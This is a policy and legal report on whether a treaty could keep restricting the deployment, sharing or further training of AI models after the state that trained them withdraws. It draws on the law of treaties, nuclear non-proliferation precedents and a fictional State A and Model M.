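# Restricting AI models trained under a treaty after a state leaves it

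## The problem: a state leaves and its models remain

A post-exit restriction on AI models is a treaty obligation that would limit what a state may do with certain models after it leaves the treaty under which it trained them. The idea responds to a gap in any agreement that regulates large-scale AI training, because a state can leave and take its trained models with it. Whether limits could still apply to those models depends on the law of treaties, the wording of the clause, and the technical question of whether anyone could recognise a model after its holder has altered it. No treaty in force contains such a restriction, so the evidence comes from related areas such as nuclear supply agreements, export controls, draft AI treaties and computer-science research on tracing one model's descent from another.

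In this report, the withdrawing state is the one that gives notice and leaves the treaty, and the remaining parties are the states that stay. A covered model is one that a state trained while it was a party and that the treaty continues to restrict after that state leaves.

### What a trained model consists of

The AI models behind chatbots and coding agents are files of numbers called weights, or parameters. To answer a question, a computer converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

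An automated training process sets a model's weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions and notes that no one can adjust them manually to give a model a particular goal. An inspector who opens a weights file can see how large the model is, but has to run it to find out much about what it can do. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and change it.

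Pre-training is the first and by far the most expensive stage. The weights start out as random numbers. The training program gives the model a passage of text, has it predict the next token, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly according to how much it contributed to that error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The usual measure of the work is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, as Scher and colleagues point out. Treaty proposals often start with this stage because a state would struggle to hide so much hardware.

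Fine-tuning continues training from existing weights, with far less data and usually far less computation. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do better in a field such as law or chemistry, but it can also undo the refusals.

In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce them. The developer needs enough of the teacher's outputs but not its weights, and the student has its own weights.

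Deployment means using a finished model, whether for paying customers, inside a ministry or in a weapon. Running a model (inference) does not change its weights.

Developers also differ in who they allow to hold a model's weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface, so it can cut off a user it no longer trusts. It could publish the weights in an afternoon, but that would be practically impossible to reverse, because it couldn't recall the copies or cut off the people using them.

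### Leaving a treaty

In a withdrawal, which older treaties call denunciation, a state ends its membership while the treaty continues for everyone else. The state usually sends a formal notice, and after a fixed period the treaty no longer governs its future conduct. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, included a rule of this kind in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. A party may give notice at any time, and its exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month period that starts when the organisation receives the notice. A notice received on 10 January therefore takes effect on 1 May.

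A survival clause keeps a named treaty obligation binding on a state after its other obligations under the treaty have ended. Private contracts often have similar terms, such as an employee's duty to keep trade secrets after leaving the job. The exit article of the Council of Europe convention has no survival clause and sets out only the notice and the waiting period. How far a state can bind itself beyond its own membership is a question for the law of treaties.

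### International AI agreements in December 2026

No treaty limits how large a model a state may train, or what it may do with the weights afterwards. The nearest thing to a binding global instrument is the Council of Europe convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and has not yet entered into force. It had 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, on the Dutch government's treaty database at Overheid.nl, lists one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe member states, and the EU's does not count towards those three.

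Even in force, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would do little about a state's stock of trained models. Its purpose is to keep the use and development of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no threshold for computation and requires no licence for training. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights. A large training run would normally be exempt until the model is released.

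The convention does cover many stages of an AI system's life. Its explanatory report lists fine-tuning, supply, deployment and even retirement, according to a legal summary on LexBlog. But the duty at each stage is to respect principles such as privacy, equality and accountability. The list does not settle whether a state could copy a model's weights to a military laboratory or sell them abroad. According to the same summary, enforcement against a party is a remote prospect.

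The treaty's weakness was partly deliberate. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which reconstructs the negotiations from interviews, reports that many EU governments preferred a looser text that many countries would join to a demanding one that few would. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, pressed for flexibility, especially on private companies. Hoxtell expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit what the treaty achieves. A survival clause for model weights would require much more from those governments.

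Other international frameworks are voluntary. Hoxtell names the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the UN's Global Digital Compact, none of which has an enforcement mechanism. The G7's Hiroshima Process guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI are also voluntary. A state or company can drop a voluntary commitment without withdrawing from a treaty, so the problem of exit hardly arises.

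*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil, signed the organization's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China says the organization aims to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. The UN also has a new universal forum on AI, but governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026). On autonomous weapons, states meeting in Geneva in November gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules (*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

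Any limit on frontier training would need the United States and China, and the two governments have at least begun to talk. After a September summit in Washington, they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither agreement covers training or weights. At the November meeting, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two are due to meet again in mid-December at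 the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs appear to be the main unfinished business.

### State A and Model M

Since no real case exists, an invented one has to serve. State A and Model M are fictional, and so is the treaty.

State A joins a treaty that requires a licence for every large training run. In its third year as a party, it obtains a licence and uses 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train Model M, which has 1 trillion parameters. In its fifth year, it gives notice and leaves, having broken no rules. A ministry or a private company may hold Model M. The treaty binds State A, so if a company holds the model, State A has to bind that company through its own law.

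Model M took roughly ten times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1 and eight times as much as gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for gpt-oss-120B. Their draft agreement would cap new training at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a fortieth of what Model M took.

Some rough arithmetic shows why exit matters. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter per token, and running a model at about two, if every parameter takes part in processing every token. On that basis:

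| Activity | Computation | Share of Model M's original training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on about 6.7 trillion tokens | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | all of it |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | about 1 part in 6,700 |
| Writing one reply of 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP | 1 part in 20 billion |

The treaty's licence applied to the step in the first row. By year five, State A no longer needs that step, and anything it might now want to do with Model M takes far fewer resources. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the model takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

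The remaining parties have reason to object. They may have held back their own training on the understanding that State A would stay under inspection. They may also have helped State A train its models, since a treaty could attract members by offering access to shared AI infrastructure. If leaving the treaty ends all restrictions on the models, a state could join to get access to the chips, train models under licence, and then leave.

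State A can reply that it paid for the training run, followed the rules and never promised to stay in the treaty forever. A permanent restriction also makes the treaty less attractive to join, and the treaty offers no protection if cautious states refuse to sign it.

A restriction on Model M also wouldn't stop State A from training a Model N after it leaves. If State A has enough chips of its own, the restriction delays it by roughly the time it needs to repeat the work. The delay is longer if State A relied on shared facilities, or on chip imports that end with its membership. The delay shrinks as Model M ages, because better algorithms and data make it possible to train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. A restriction on a five-year-old model might be worth very little, unless that model is still a useful starting point for a new one.

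### Deploying, sharing and training further

"Restricting Model M" could mean any of three prohibitions, and a treaty might adopt one without the others.

A restriction on deployment would bar State A from running Model M, either for any purpose or only for listed ones such as military planning. It is meant to prevent State A from gaining an economic or military advantage, without inspection, from a model that the treaty allowed only under supervision. A public chatbot would be easy to notice, but use inside a closed government network would not be. The drafters would also have to decide whether State A's own researchers using Model M to write code for Model M's successor counts as deployment.

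A restriction on sharing would forbid State A to sell, give away or publish the weights, in order to keep the model from states and private groups that never accepted the treaty's limits. Selling access through a programming interface is a harder case. The customer never receives the weights, but with enough of the model's answers can train a student model to imitate it, which is called distillation. A clause that covered only weights would not prevent this.

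A restriction on further training would stop State A from using Model M's weights as the starting point for another model. It is meant to prevent State A from building a more dangerous model, or removing the safeguards, with a small fraction of the original computation. Either result would be a derivative, meaning a model made by changing a covered model's weights. How much change turns a derivative into a new model depends on the definition, and State A would have a strong incentive to argue for a low threshold.

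State A can reverse some breaches of these prohibitions but not others. It can switch off a deployed model, and it can delete a fine-tuned version, provided the other governments believe it has done so. But if it publishes the weights of Model M online in year six and changes its mind in year seven, people in other countries will already have copies, which they can run and retrain without any obligation under the treaty.

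## Whether a treaty obligation can outlast membership

Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties, sets the general rule on what a state still owes after it leaves a treaty. Much of the Convention restates customary law, so it matters even to governments that never joined it. The default under Article 70 favours the state that leaves, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

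### Article 70 applied to Model M

The English text printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), East Germany's law gazette, sets default rules that apply unless "the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree". Paragraph 1(a) releases the parties "from any obligation further to perform the treaty". Paragraph 1(b) preserves any "right, obligation or legal situation" that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before it ended. Paragraph 2 extends these rules to a single state that leaves a multilateral treaty, starting on the date its withdrawal takes effect.

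Suppose State A's treaty has no survival clause. Once State A's exit takes effect, it no longer needs a licence for large training runs, and any treaty limits on deploying or sharing its models end. It can run Model M for its army, sell the weights, or use them as the starting point for Model N. If it trained the model on its own chips, it doesn't need paragraph 1(b) to protect its possession of the weights, because it didn't get them through the treaty.

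The remaining parties would rely on the word "obligation" in paragraph 1(b). If the treaty body licensed Model M's training run on condition that State A keep the weights at two named sites, their best argument is probably that State A took on this obligation for one particular model, by carrying out the treaty, and that the obligation therefore survives withdrawal. State A would reply that a licence condition cannot outlast the licensing system it depends on. It might add that the licence is itself a "legal situation", which entitles it to keep the model.

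State A has the stronger case. If paragraph 1(b) preserved every ongoing duty, paragraph 1(a) would release a departing state from almost nothing. Paragraph 1(b) more plausibly covers what the parties had already completed or what was already due, such as an unpaid contribution to the treaty body's budget.

The result changes if the treaty expressly extends an obligation beyond withdrawal. Suppose it bars a state, even after withdrawing, from transferring the weights of any model it trained as a party. Article 70 releases a withdrawing state from its obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise, so State A would no longer have to apply for licences or file reports, but it still could not transfer Model M's weights. Article 70 does not limit how long such an obligation can last or require that other states supplied what it covers.

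The drafters would need to be specific, though, because leaving the treaty would release State A from any obligation they did not expressly preserve. A ban on transfers would not stop State A from deploying Model M at home. Without a matching right of inspection, the remaining parties could not check whether State A was complying with a ban, because their inspectors would lose access when it left.

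Article 70 also allows the parties to "otherwise agree" at the time of exit. The remaining parties could offer State A continued chip imports in return for limits on Model M. But State A would already have the trained model, so it would probably ask for more than it would have in year one.

### The dispute over nuclear safeguards

The closest legal dispute concerns the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each of these states also signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that the state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under Article 26 of the standard agreement, these safeguards stay in force for as long as the state remains a party to the NPT. Nothing requires them to continue after it withdraws, which the Carnegie Endowment (2015) called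 one of the main outstanding loopholes.

John Carlson, of the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, argued in a 2009 research paper that some duties survive a state's withdrawal from a treaty. In a sentence quoted in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (Joyner 2012), he relies on the Vienna Convention to argue that the state must still perform obligations that "accrued" before it validly left.

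Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, rejects this as a misstatement of Article 70. He reads paragraph 1(a) as ending the safeguards duties and 1(b) as mainly protecting the state that leaves. NPT members often receive civilian nuclear technology and material because they are members. They keep their rights to it when they leave, and no general rule obliges them to dismantle or return it. Joyner also points out that a state can only breach an obligation that binds it at the time, so a departing state cannot breach its safeguards duties once Article 26 has ended the safeguards agreement.

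Joyner groups Carlson with A. F. Perez, who wrote on the same question in 1994, but Perez's claim is much narrower. Perez accepts that the IAEA's right to apply safeguards ends with withdrawal. Perez argues only that a special inspection should survive withdrawal if the IAEA requested it before the state left and it concerns suspicious activity from when the state was still a member.

Carlson's later writing also brings the two sides closer. *Strengthening the NPT and IAEA Safeguards* (Carlson 2010) summarises the work of an international commission on non-proliferation set up by Australia and Japan. The commission's research papers identified the lapse of the safeguards agreement when a state leaves the NPT as a serious weakness. The commission suggested a protocol that would keep safeguards on all existing nuclear material and facilities permanently. Such a protocol would have little point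 if the ordinary duties survived withdrawal by themselves.

Joyner therefore seems right about continuing duties under a treaty that does not address them, and his case is strongest for the NPT, where the safeguards agreement has an explicit end point. The duty to accept a pending inspection, which Perez discusses, is more likely to survive withdrawal because the request creates a specific obligation before the state leaves. Suppose the treaty body asked in year four to inspect the data centre where State A trained Model M, and State A stalled until its exit took effect. On Perez's reasoning, State A would still have to let the inspectors in. The inspectors might learn how much computation the training run used, but the treaty would give them no power over what State A did with the model next.

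Even Joyner accepts that if a separate agreement provides for safeguards on specified materials after a state leaves the NPT, that agreement continues on its own terms. He objects to duties that lawyers infer when a treaty does not state them, so his argument does not rule out an express survival clause.

### A model trained at home

Model M differs from much of the nuclear material in this debate because State A may have made it without any foreign help. Governments that wanted to restrict states leaving the NPT often focused on what those states had imported. In 2004, France argued that a withdrawing state should return the materials, facilities and technologies it had acquired from others. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal* (2005), doubt that this rule would have taken much from North Korea. Its plutonium came from a reactor copied from a public British design, and the uranium fuel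 probably came largely from its own mines.

A rule requiring the return of imports would do even less to restrict Model M. If State A's engineers trained it with published methods on domestic chips, State A would have nothing to return. If State A used shared facilities or imported chips, a duty to return the hardware would make further training harder, but State A would still have the finished weights.

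The European Union proposed a broader rule before the NPT's 2005 Review Conference. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) quotes both parts of the proposal. All nuclear materials, equipment, technologies and facilities that a state had developed for peaceful purposes while a member would stay restricted to peaceful uses, under safeguards, after it left. The state would also have to freeze and stop using any of these it had acquired abroad, with a view to dismantling them or returning them to the supplier. Because the restriction to peaceful uses would cover facilities a state had built itself, an equivalent rule in an AI treaty could cover Model M.

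Bunn and Timerbaev, who both helped negotiate the NPT, support the EU's position. They argue that a state that joins tells the world it will use its nuclear facilities peacefully, and should not be free to make weapons with them after it leaves. The remaining parties could make a similar argument to State A, since they tolerated Model M on the understanding that it would stay under supervision. This is a good argument for writing a survival clause into an AI treaty, but a weak basis for claiming that a treaty that doesn't mention survival already implies it.

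The NPT's parties have found it very hard to add such a rule later. The 2005 conference agreed on none of the proposals. Carlson reports that in 2010 withdrawal came up only in a review that the conference president issued without consensus. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (2024), a working paper by eleven governments, still had "discouraging withdrawal" in its title. The conference in May 2026 also failed to agree on a final document, according to a headline listed with 每经网's *伊朗议会官员：退出《不扩散核武器条约》计划已准备就绪* (2026), a Chinese news brief on Iran's preparations to leave the NPT.

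Iran could soon make it urgent to settle whether treaty obligations outlast membership. On 28 March 2026, a member of its parliament introduced a bill to leave the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (2026). Members were still debating an exit in mid-November (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). The parties to an AI treaty would be much more likely to agree on a clause keeping obligations in force after withdrawal before any of them has a reason to leave.

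### Breaches committed before exit

A state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. The UN Security Council affirmed this for the NPT in resolution 1887 (2009). Joyner regards it as an ordinary application of Article 70, so on this point he agrees with those who argue that some duties survive withdrawal.

The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, has said that a state responsible for a breach must stop it if it is still going on, not repeat it, and make full reparation for the injury. Joyner doubts that this helps much in arms control. If a state secretly violated the NPT, it would be hard to decide which other states it had injured and what could compensate them. He agrees with another lawyer, Matthew Happold, that the law of responsibility applies to such cases in theory but has little relevance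 in practice.

It might be slightly more useful for AI. Suppose State A had trained Model M without a licence. Reparation can include restoring the situation that existed before the breach, so the remaining parties could demand that State A delete the weights. However, they might never be sure that it had deleted every copy.

State A declared Model M and trained it under licence, so it did nothing wrong in training the model and has nothing to repair. If the treaty doesn't address obligations after withdrawal, it no longer binds State A in year six, so deploying the model then isn't a breach either. Responsibility for past violations might give the remaining parties a claim over a model that State A had trained in secret, but it gives them none over Model M.

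A state that has given notice of withdrawal remains fully bound by the treaty until it exits. If the treaty forbids publishing weights and State A publishes Model M's weights during this period, State A breaches the treaty and remains responsible for that breach after it leaves.

### What the Security Council can impose

The Security Council can create obligations for a state that has not agreed to them. Under the UN Charter, it may order sanctions or the use of force if it finds a threat to the peace. It could therefore impose limits on Model M even if the AI treaty has no survival clause.

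The NPT's exit procedure also involves the Council. Under Article X, a party may leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the Council, with a statement of those events. Lawyers disagree on whether anyone else can reject the party's reasons.

Joyner argues, in the first part of his study, that only the withdrawing state may judge its reasons for leaving, and that it must do so in good faith. He relies on the wording of the NPT's withdrawal clause and on state practice. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a nearly identical clause, no state disputed its legal right to leave. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, conclude that the UN Security Council may review and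 judge a state's reasons but may not veto its exit.

Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the Security Council can prohibit a withdrawal or attach conditions to it. They note that the American and Soviet negotiators took the withdrawal clause from the 1963 test ban treaty and added the notice to the Council and the statement of reasons. Brazil complained that these additions would limit the right to withdraw. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, the Soviet representative agreed and justified the limits by citing the Council's responsibility for peace and security. But Bunn and Timerbaev quote a fuller version of his statement, in which he explained that the notice would help the Council do its job. That suggests a duty to inform the Council more than a duty to get its permission. In any case, the Council's power to act against a threat comes from the UN Charter and continues after the notice period.

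North Korea is the only state to have left the NPT. It gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA had asked to inspect undeclared sites, and suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, North Korea revived the notice and claimed that its withdrawal needed only one more day to take effect. Bunn and Rhinelander report that China opposed binding action by the Security Council both times, and in 2003 the Council did nothing.

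Even the date of North Korea's withdrawal is open to dispute. The legal scholar Masahiko Asada, whom Joyner follows, puts it at 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement. According to DW, some UN documents still describe North Korea's status as uncertain. An AI treaty would need a clear date, because Article 70 releases a state from its obligations only when its withdrawal takes effect. If State A sold Model M during a disputed three months, it would be unclear whether the sale was lawful.

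The Council took much firmer action once North Korea had tested nuclear weapons. It adopted resolution 1718 after the first test in 2006 and resolution 1874 after the second in 2009. In both, it demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the NPT and IAEA safeguards. It also decided that North Korea must abandon its nuclear weapons programme and comply with the terms of a safeguards agreement. Goldschmidt observes in *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* (2020) that the sanctions came after a nuclear test, not after the exit itself. North Korea has neither returned to the treaty nor given up its weapons.

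Joyner argues that the Council would exceed its authority if it ordered a state to rejoin the NPT, because treaties rest on consent. He asks what limits the Council would have if it could force a treaty on an unwilling state. He cites Jozef Goldblat, an arms control specialist, who also held that the Council can neither permit nor prohibit withdrawals. Bunn and Rhinelander, by contrast, hold that the Council could even authorise force to stop a former member from doing what the NPT would have forbidden.

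For Model M, the Council could avoid much of this argument. It could find that the spread of the model threatened international peace and order State A not to transfer the weights, without ordering it back into the AI treaty. That order would create a new obligation under the Charter, so it wouldn't matter whether the treaty obligation had survived.

The veto is the harder obstacle. A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. The United States and China could therefore each stop any measure against themselves or a state they wanted to protect. Ford, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, discusses a proposal by Goldschmidt that the Security Council adopt a binding general resolution before the next withdrawal, so that it would not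 have to agree on the rule during a crisis. But the permanent members would have to accept the rule first, and a rule on AI might well apply to their own models.

### What consent can and cannot do

If the Council is unlikely to act, the restriction depends on what State A agreed to when it joined. International law allows State A to accept in year one that certain limits will apply to its models after it leaves, and regretting this in year six does not release it. The drafters would have to exempt this survival clause from the exit article so that a notice of withdrawal does not end it. They could also bar a state from denouncing the clause separately, or allow it only after a fixed number of years. Under the Vienna Convention, as Bunn and Timerbaev note, a state may withdraw only as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties.

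State A could repudiate the clause anyway. According to Nielsen and Simpson, the Soviet Union maintained during the NPT negotiations that states always have a sovereign right to withdraw, with or without an exit article. State A might claim the same right to withdraw from the survival clause. It could also argue from treaty law, for example that another party had broken the treaty first or that circumstances had changed fundamentally since it joined. The legal test for changed circumstances is strict, but a government could easily make the argument in public about a technology that changes as fast as AI.

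A survival clause would still improve the remaining parties' legal position. Without one, State A would not breach the treaty by selling or deploying Model M after its exit. The clause would make those acts a breach, so the remaining parties could demand that State A stop, claim reparation, and take countermeasures, such as suspending obligations they owe it under other agreements. They would first have to show that the model State A sold or ran was Model M or a derivative of it.

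## How nuclear agreements keep hold of material produced under them

The United States attaches conditions to its nuclear exports that outlast its agreement with the buyer's government. A country that buys an American reactor must keep the reactor, and any plutonium it makes there, under safeguards for as long as it has them. This is the closest working precedent for restricting Model M after State A leaves. However, a country accepts these conditions when it buys something, and State A may have bought nothing.

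### Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act

Section 123 forbids significant civilian nuclear exports, such as reactors, their critical parts and their fuel, until the buyer's government has an agreement for cooperation with the United States. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer for Congress, lists nine criteria that an agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state must meet. The President may exempt an agreement from any of them, but no agreement now in force has such an exemption.

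Under the first criterion, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the partner must guarantee safeguards for as long as the material or equipment stays under its jurisdiction or control, "irrespective of the duration of other provisions in the agreement". The duty therefore lasts until the partner no longer has the item, even if the agreement is cancelled. On the same principle, State A's obligations would last as long as it held Model M, even if it left the AI treaty.

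The guarantee also covers nuclear material "produced through the use of" what the United States supplied. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which can't fuel a bomb. In a running reactor, some of it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a state can separate chemically and put in a weapon. If a country buys an American reactor and loads it with uranium from its own mines, the safeguards still apply to the plutonium it makes, because the reactor came from the United States.

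Other criteria roughly match the three restrictions that a treaty might place on Model M:

| Restriction on Model M | Nearest condition in section 123 |
|---|---|
| Deployment | No use in nuclear explosives or for any other military purpose |
| Sharing | No transfer to unauthorised persons, or out of the partner's control, without US consent |
| Further training | No enrichment or reprocessing without prior US approval |

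The last pair is the loosest match, but enrichment and fine-tuning can each turn a permitted item into a more dangerous one, and the holder can do either alone.

Another criterion applies to knowledge. If the partner uses "sensitive nuclear technology" from the United States to build its own plant, all the same conditions apply to that plant and the material it makes. The term covers unpublished information, such as drawings, that is important for building or running facilities like enrichment plants.

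The United States must have the right to demand its exports back if the partner sets off a nuclear explosive, or terminates or abrogates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. This right also covers material the partner produced with those exports, but not technology, presumably because a country cannot give back what its engineers have learned.

### What survives in the US-UK agreement

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018) is the text of a section 123 agreement that Britain and the United States signed in Washington in May 2018. They needed it because Britain was leaving Euratom, the European nuclear community, and with it the 1996 agreement that governed its nuclear trade with the United States. The two governments agreed to draw up joint inventories of existing items and to treat everything on them as if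 it had been transferred under the new agreement.

The agreement runs for 30 years, and either government can end it with a year's notice. Article 20(3), the survival clause, keeps six articles in force after the agreement ends, for as long as any covered item "remains in the territory or under the jurisdiction or control of either Party". Those articles cover storage, transfers to third countries, reprocessing and enrichment, physical security, peaceful use, and safeguards. The obligations can end sooner if both governments agree in writing that the material is no longer usable or that no one could practically recover it.

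The right of return is in Article 19, which is not one of the six articles listed as surviving. Article 19 applies "at any time following entry into force", so a government could argue that it survives too, but its partner could argue that the list excludes it. The list also omits Article 18, which requires each side to keep inventories. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid such arguments by naming every article they want to survive, including those on records and inspection.

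The agreement preserves a back-up form of inspection, because the minute attached to it also survives. If IAEA safeguards stop operating, either government may review the design of facilities, demand records and send its own inspectors. The inspectors must be acceptable to the other government, which may not refuse them unreasonably. A ban on transferring Model M would need a similar provision.

Even while Article 19 clearly applies, a government that wants its goods back must consult the other government first, agree with it on the quantity, and pay fair market value for what it takes. Unresolved disputes go to arbitration only if both governments agree.

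The minute also sets a proportional rule for material of mixed origin. Suppose a British-built reactor runs on fuel that is 40% American and produces 100 kilograms of plutonium. American rights over storage, transfers and reprocessing then apply to 40 kilograms. If Britain puts those 40 kilograms into a 200-kilogram batch of new fuel, the American share of whatever that batch produces is 20%, and the same calculation applies to later generations. No one has to track individual atoms, because the agreement treats equivalent material as interchangeable. If the reactor is American, the proportional rule does not apply and American rights cover all of the plutonium.

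That arithmetic would not work for Model M. If 40% of the chips used to train it came from abroad, an inspector could not lock up 40% of the weights and leave State A with a working model. An AI treaty would instead need a threshold above which the whole model counts as produced with foreign help.

### Safeguards on a single reactor

Some IAEA safeguards agreements also attach obligations to particular items. Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, distinguishes three kinds of safeguards arrangement. A comprehensive agreement, which the NPT requires of members without nuclear weapons, covers all of a state's existing and future nuclear material. It also lets inspectors investigate whether the state has undeclared material. An item-specific agreement, based on the IAEA document INFCIRC/66, covers only the materials, facilities or equipment it names. Governments can also write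 an arrangement for a particular situation, as they did for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

Item-specific agreements date from the 1960s, before the NPT. Suppliers wanted assurance about the reactors they were selling, and buyers often had other facilities that they would not open to inspectors. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, still have such agreements.

When a state leaves the NPT, its comprehensive safeguards agreement lapses, but an item-specific agreement does not depend on the NPT. An item-specific agreement could still expire on a fixed date while a supplied reactor was running. GOV/1621, a 1973 IAEA memorandum, addressed this problem by calling for agreements to last as long as the state was actually using the supplied items. Obligations on those items, and on material produced with them, would continue until the IAEA ended the safeguards.

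In 1977 North Korea accepted an item-specific safeguards agreement covering the IRT, a Soviet-supplied research reactor at Yongbyon. It joined the NPT in 1985 and brought a comprehensive agreement into force in 1992, which suspended the 1977 agreement. The comprehensive agreement lapsed when North Korea left the NPT in 2003. According to Carlson, the 1977 agreement should then have legally revived, but it has remained dormant.

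Even the legal position is uncertain. Other NPT members do not recognise North Korea's exit as valid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. If they are right, the comprehensive agreement never lapsed, so the older one was not revived. Carlson notes that the IAEA asked the NPT's members for guidance on North Korea's status but did not get it.

The 1977 agreement had no practical effect after 2003. In 2007, North Korea let inspectors return to monitor a freeze at Yongbyon, but under a new, informal arrangement. The Soviet-supplied reactor was outside the freeze and kept operating, and North Korea did not allow safeguards there. The inspectors had to leave in 2009.

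A working item-specific agreement would not have changed much, because it covered only one reactor. Most of North Korea's plutonium came from another reactor at Yongbyon, a home-built copy of a British one, and no supplier had been in a position to ask for an agreement covering it. Likewise, if State A trained Model M on its own chips, no supplier could have asked for an agreement covering the model.

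### Proposals for states that leave the NPT

Several groups of governments have tried to extend obligations of this kind to every state that leaves the NPT. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* describes a 2008 paper in which the United States and South Korea called on all states to stop nuclear cooperation with a country that withdraws. They also asked for steps to ensure that such a country could no longer benefit from material it had acquired as a member, including eliminating the material or returning it to the supplier. The Security Council would ensure that IAEA safeguards continued.

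The Security Council partly took up these proposals in 2009 with Resolution 1887, which urged governments to make permanent safeguards a condition of nuclear supply and encouraged suppliers to seek the return of their goods after a withdrawal. Neither request was binding. When Ford wrote, almost 19 years after North Korea's exit, the resolution was the only action anyone had taken on the proposals.

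The broadest support came from 39 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, which put forward the NPT Review Conference paper *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Like the EU's 2005 proposal, the paper would have kept a departing state's peaceful nuclear programme, including facilities it had built itself, under safeguards and limited to peaceful use. Suppliers could also require the state to return or dismantle what they had sold it. If a supplier did not ask for the goods back, or could not take them for technical reasons, they would stay under safeguards for their lifetime.

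Ford blames Russia and China for much of the failure to act, arguing that both tolerate proliferation when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. Their support for the 2015 paper doesn't fit that account very well, but signing it committed them to little. The paper did not propose amending the NPT, and its provisions on supply contracts and returns described only what governments "could" do. China's efforts to keep the Security Council from acting on North Korea's exit are better evidence for Ford's view.

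Many states in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, object for a different reason. They regard the NPT as unfair because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and they don't want to make it harder to leave. Ford thinks they misread the treaty's history, but he accepts part of the case against new restrictions. A state that joined a treaty with an exit clause has some reason to complain if the others later change the terms of leaving. A buyer that agreed to permanent conditions when it ordered a reactor does not. This may help explain why those conditions exist but a general rule doesn't.

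The next papers differed mainly in what they covered. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022), from a group of twelve countries, said that safeguards should continue on scientific and technological information as well as on material and equipment, but its proposed right of return did not cover information. In 2024, the Vienna Group of Ten wanted everything a state had acquired under the NPT's provisions on peaceful use to stay under IAEA or back-up safeguards. It also encouraged suppliers to adopt standard clauses on return and dismantling, so that none would have to negotiate its own.

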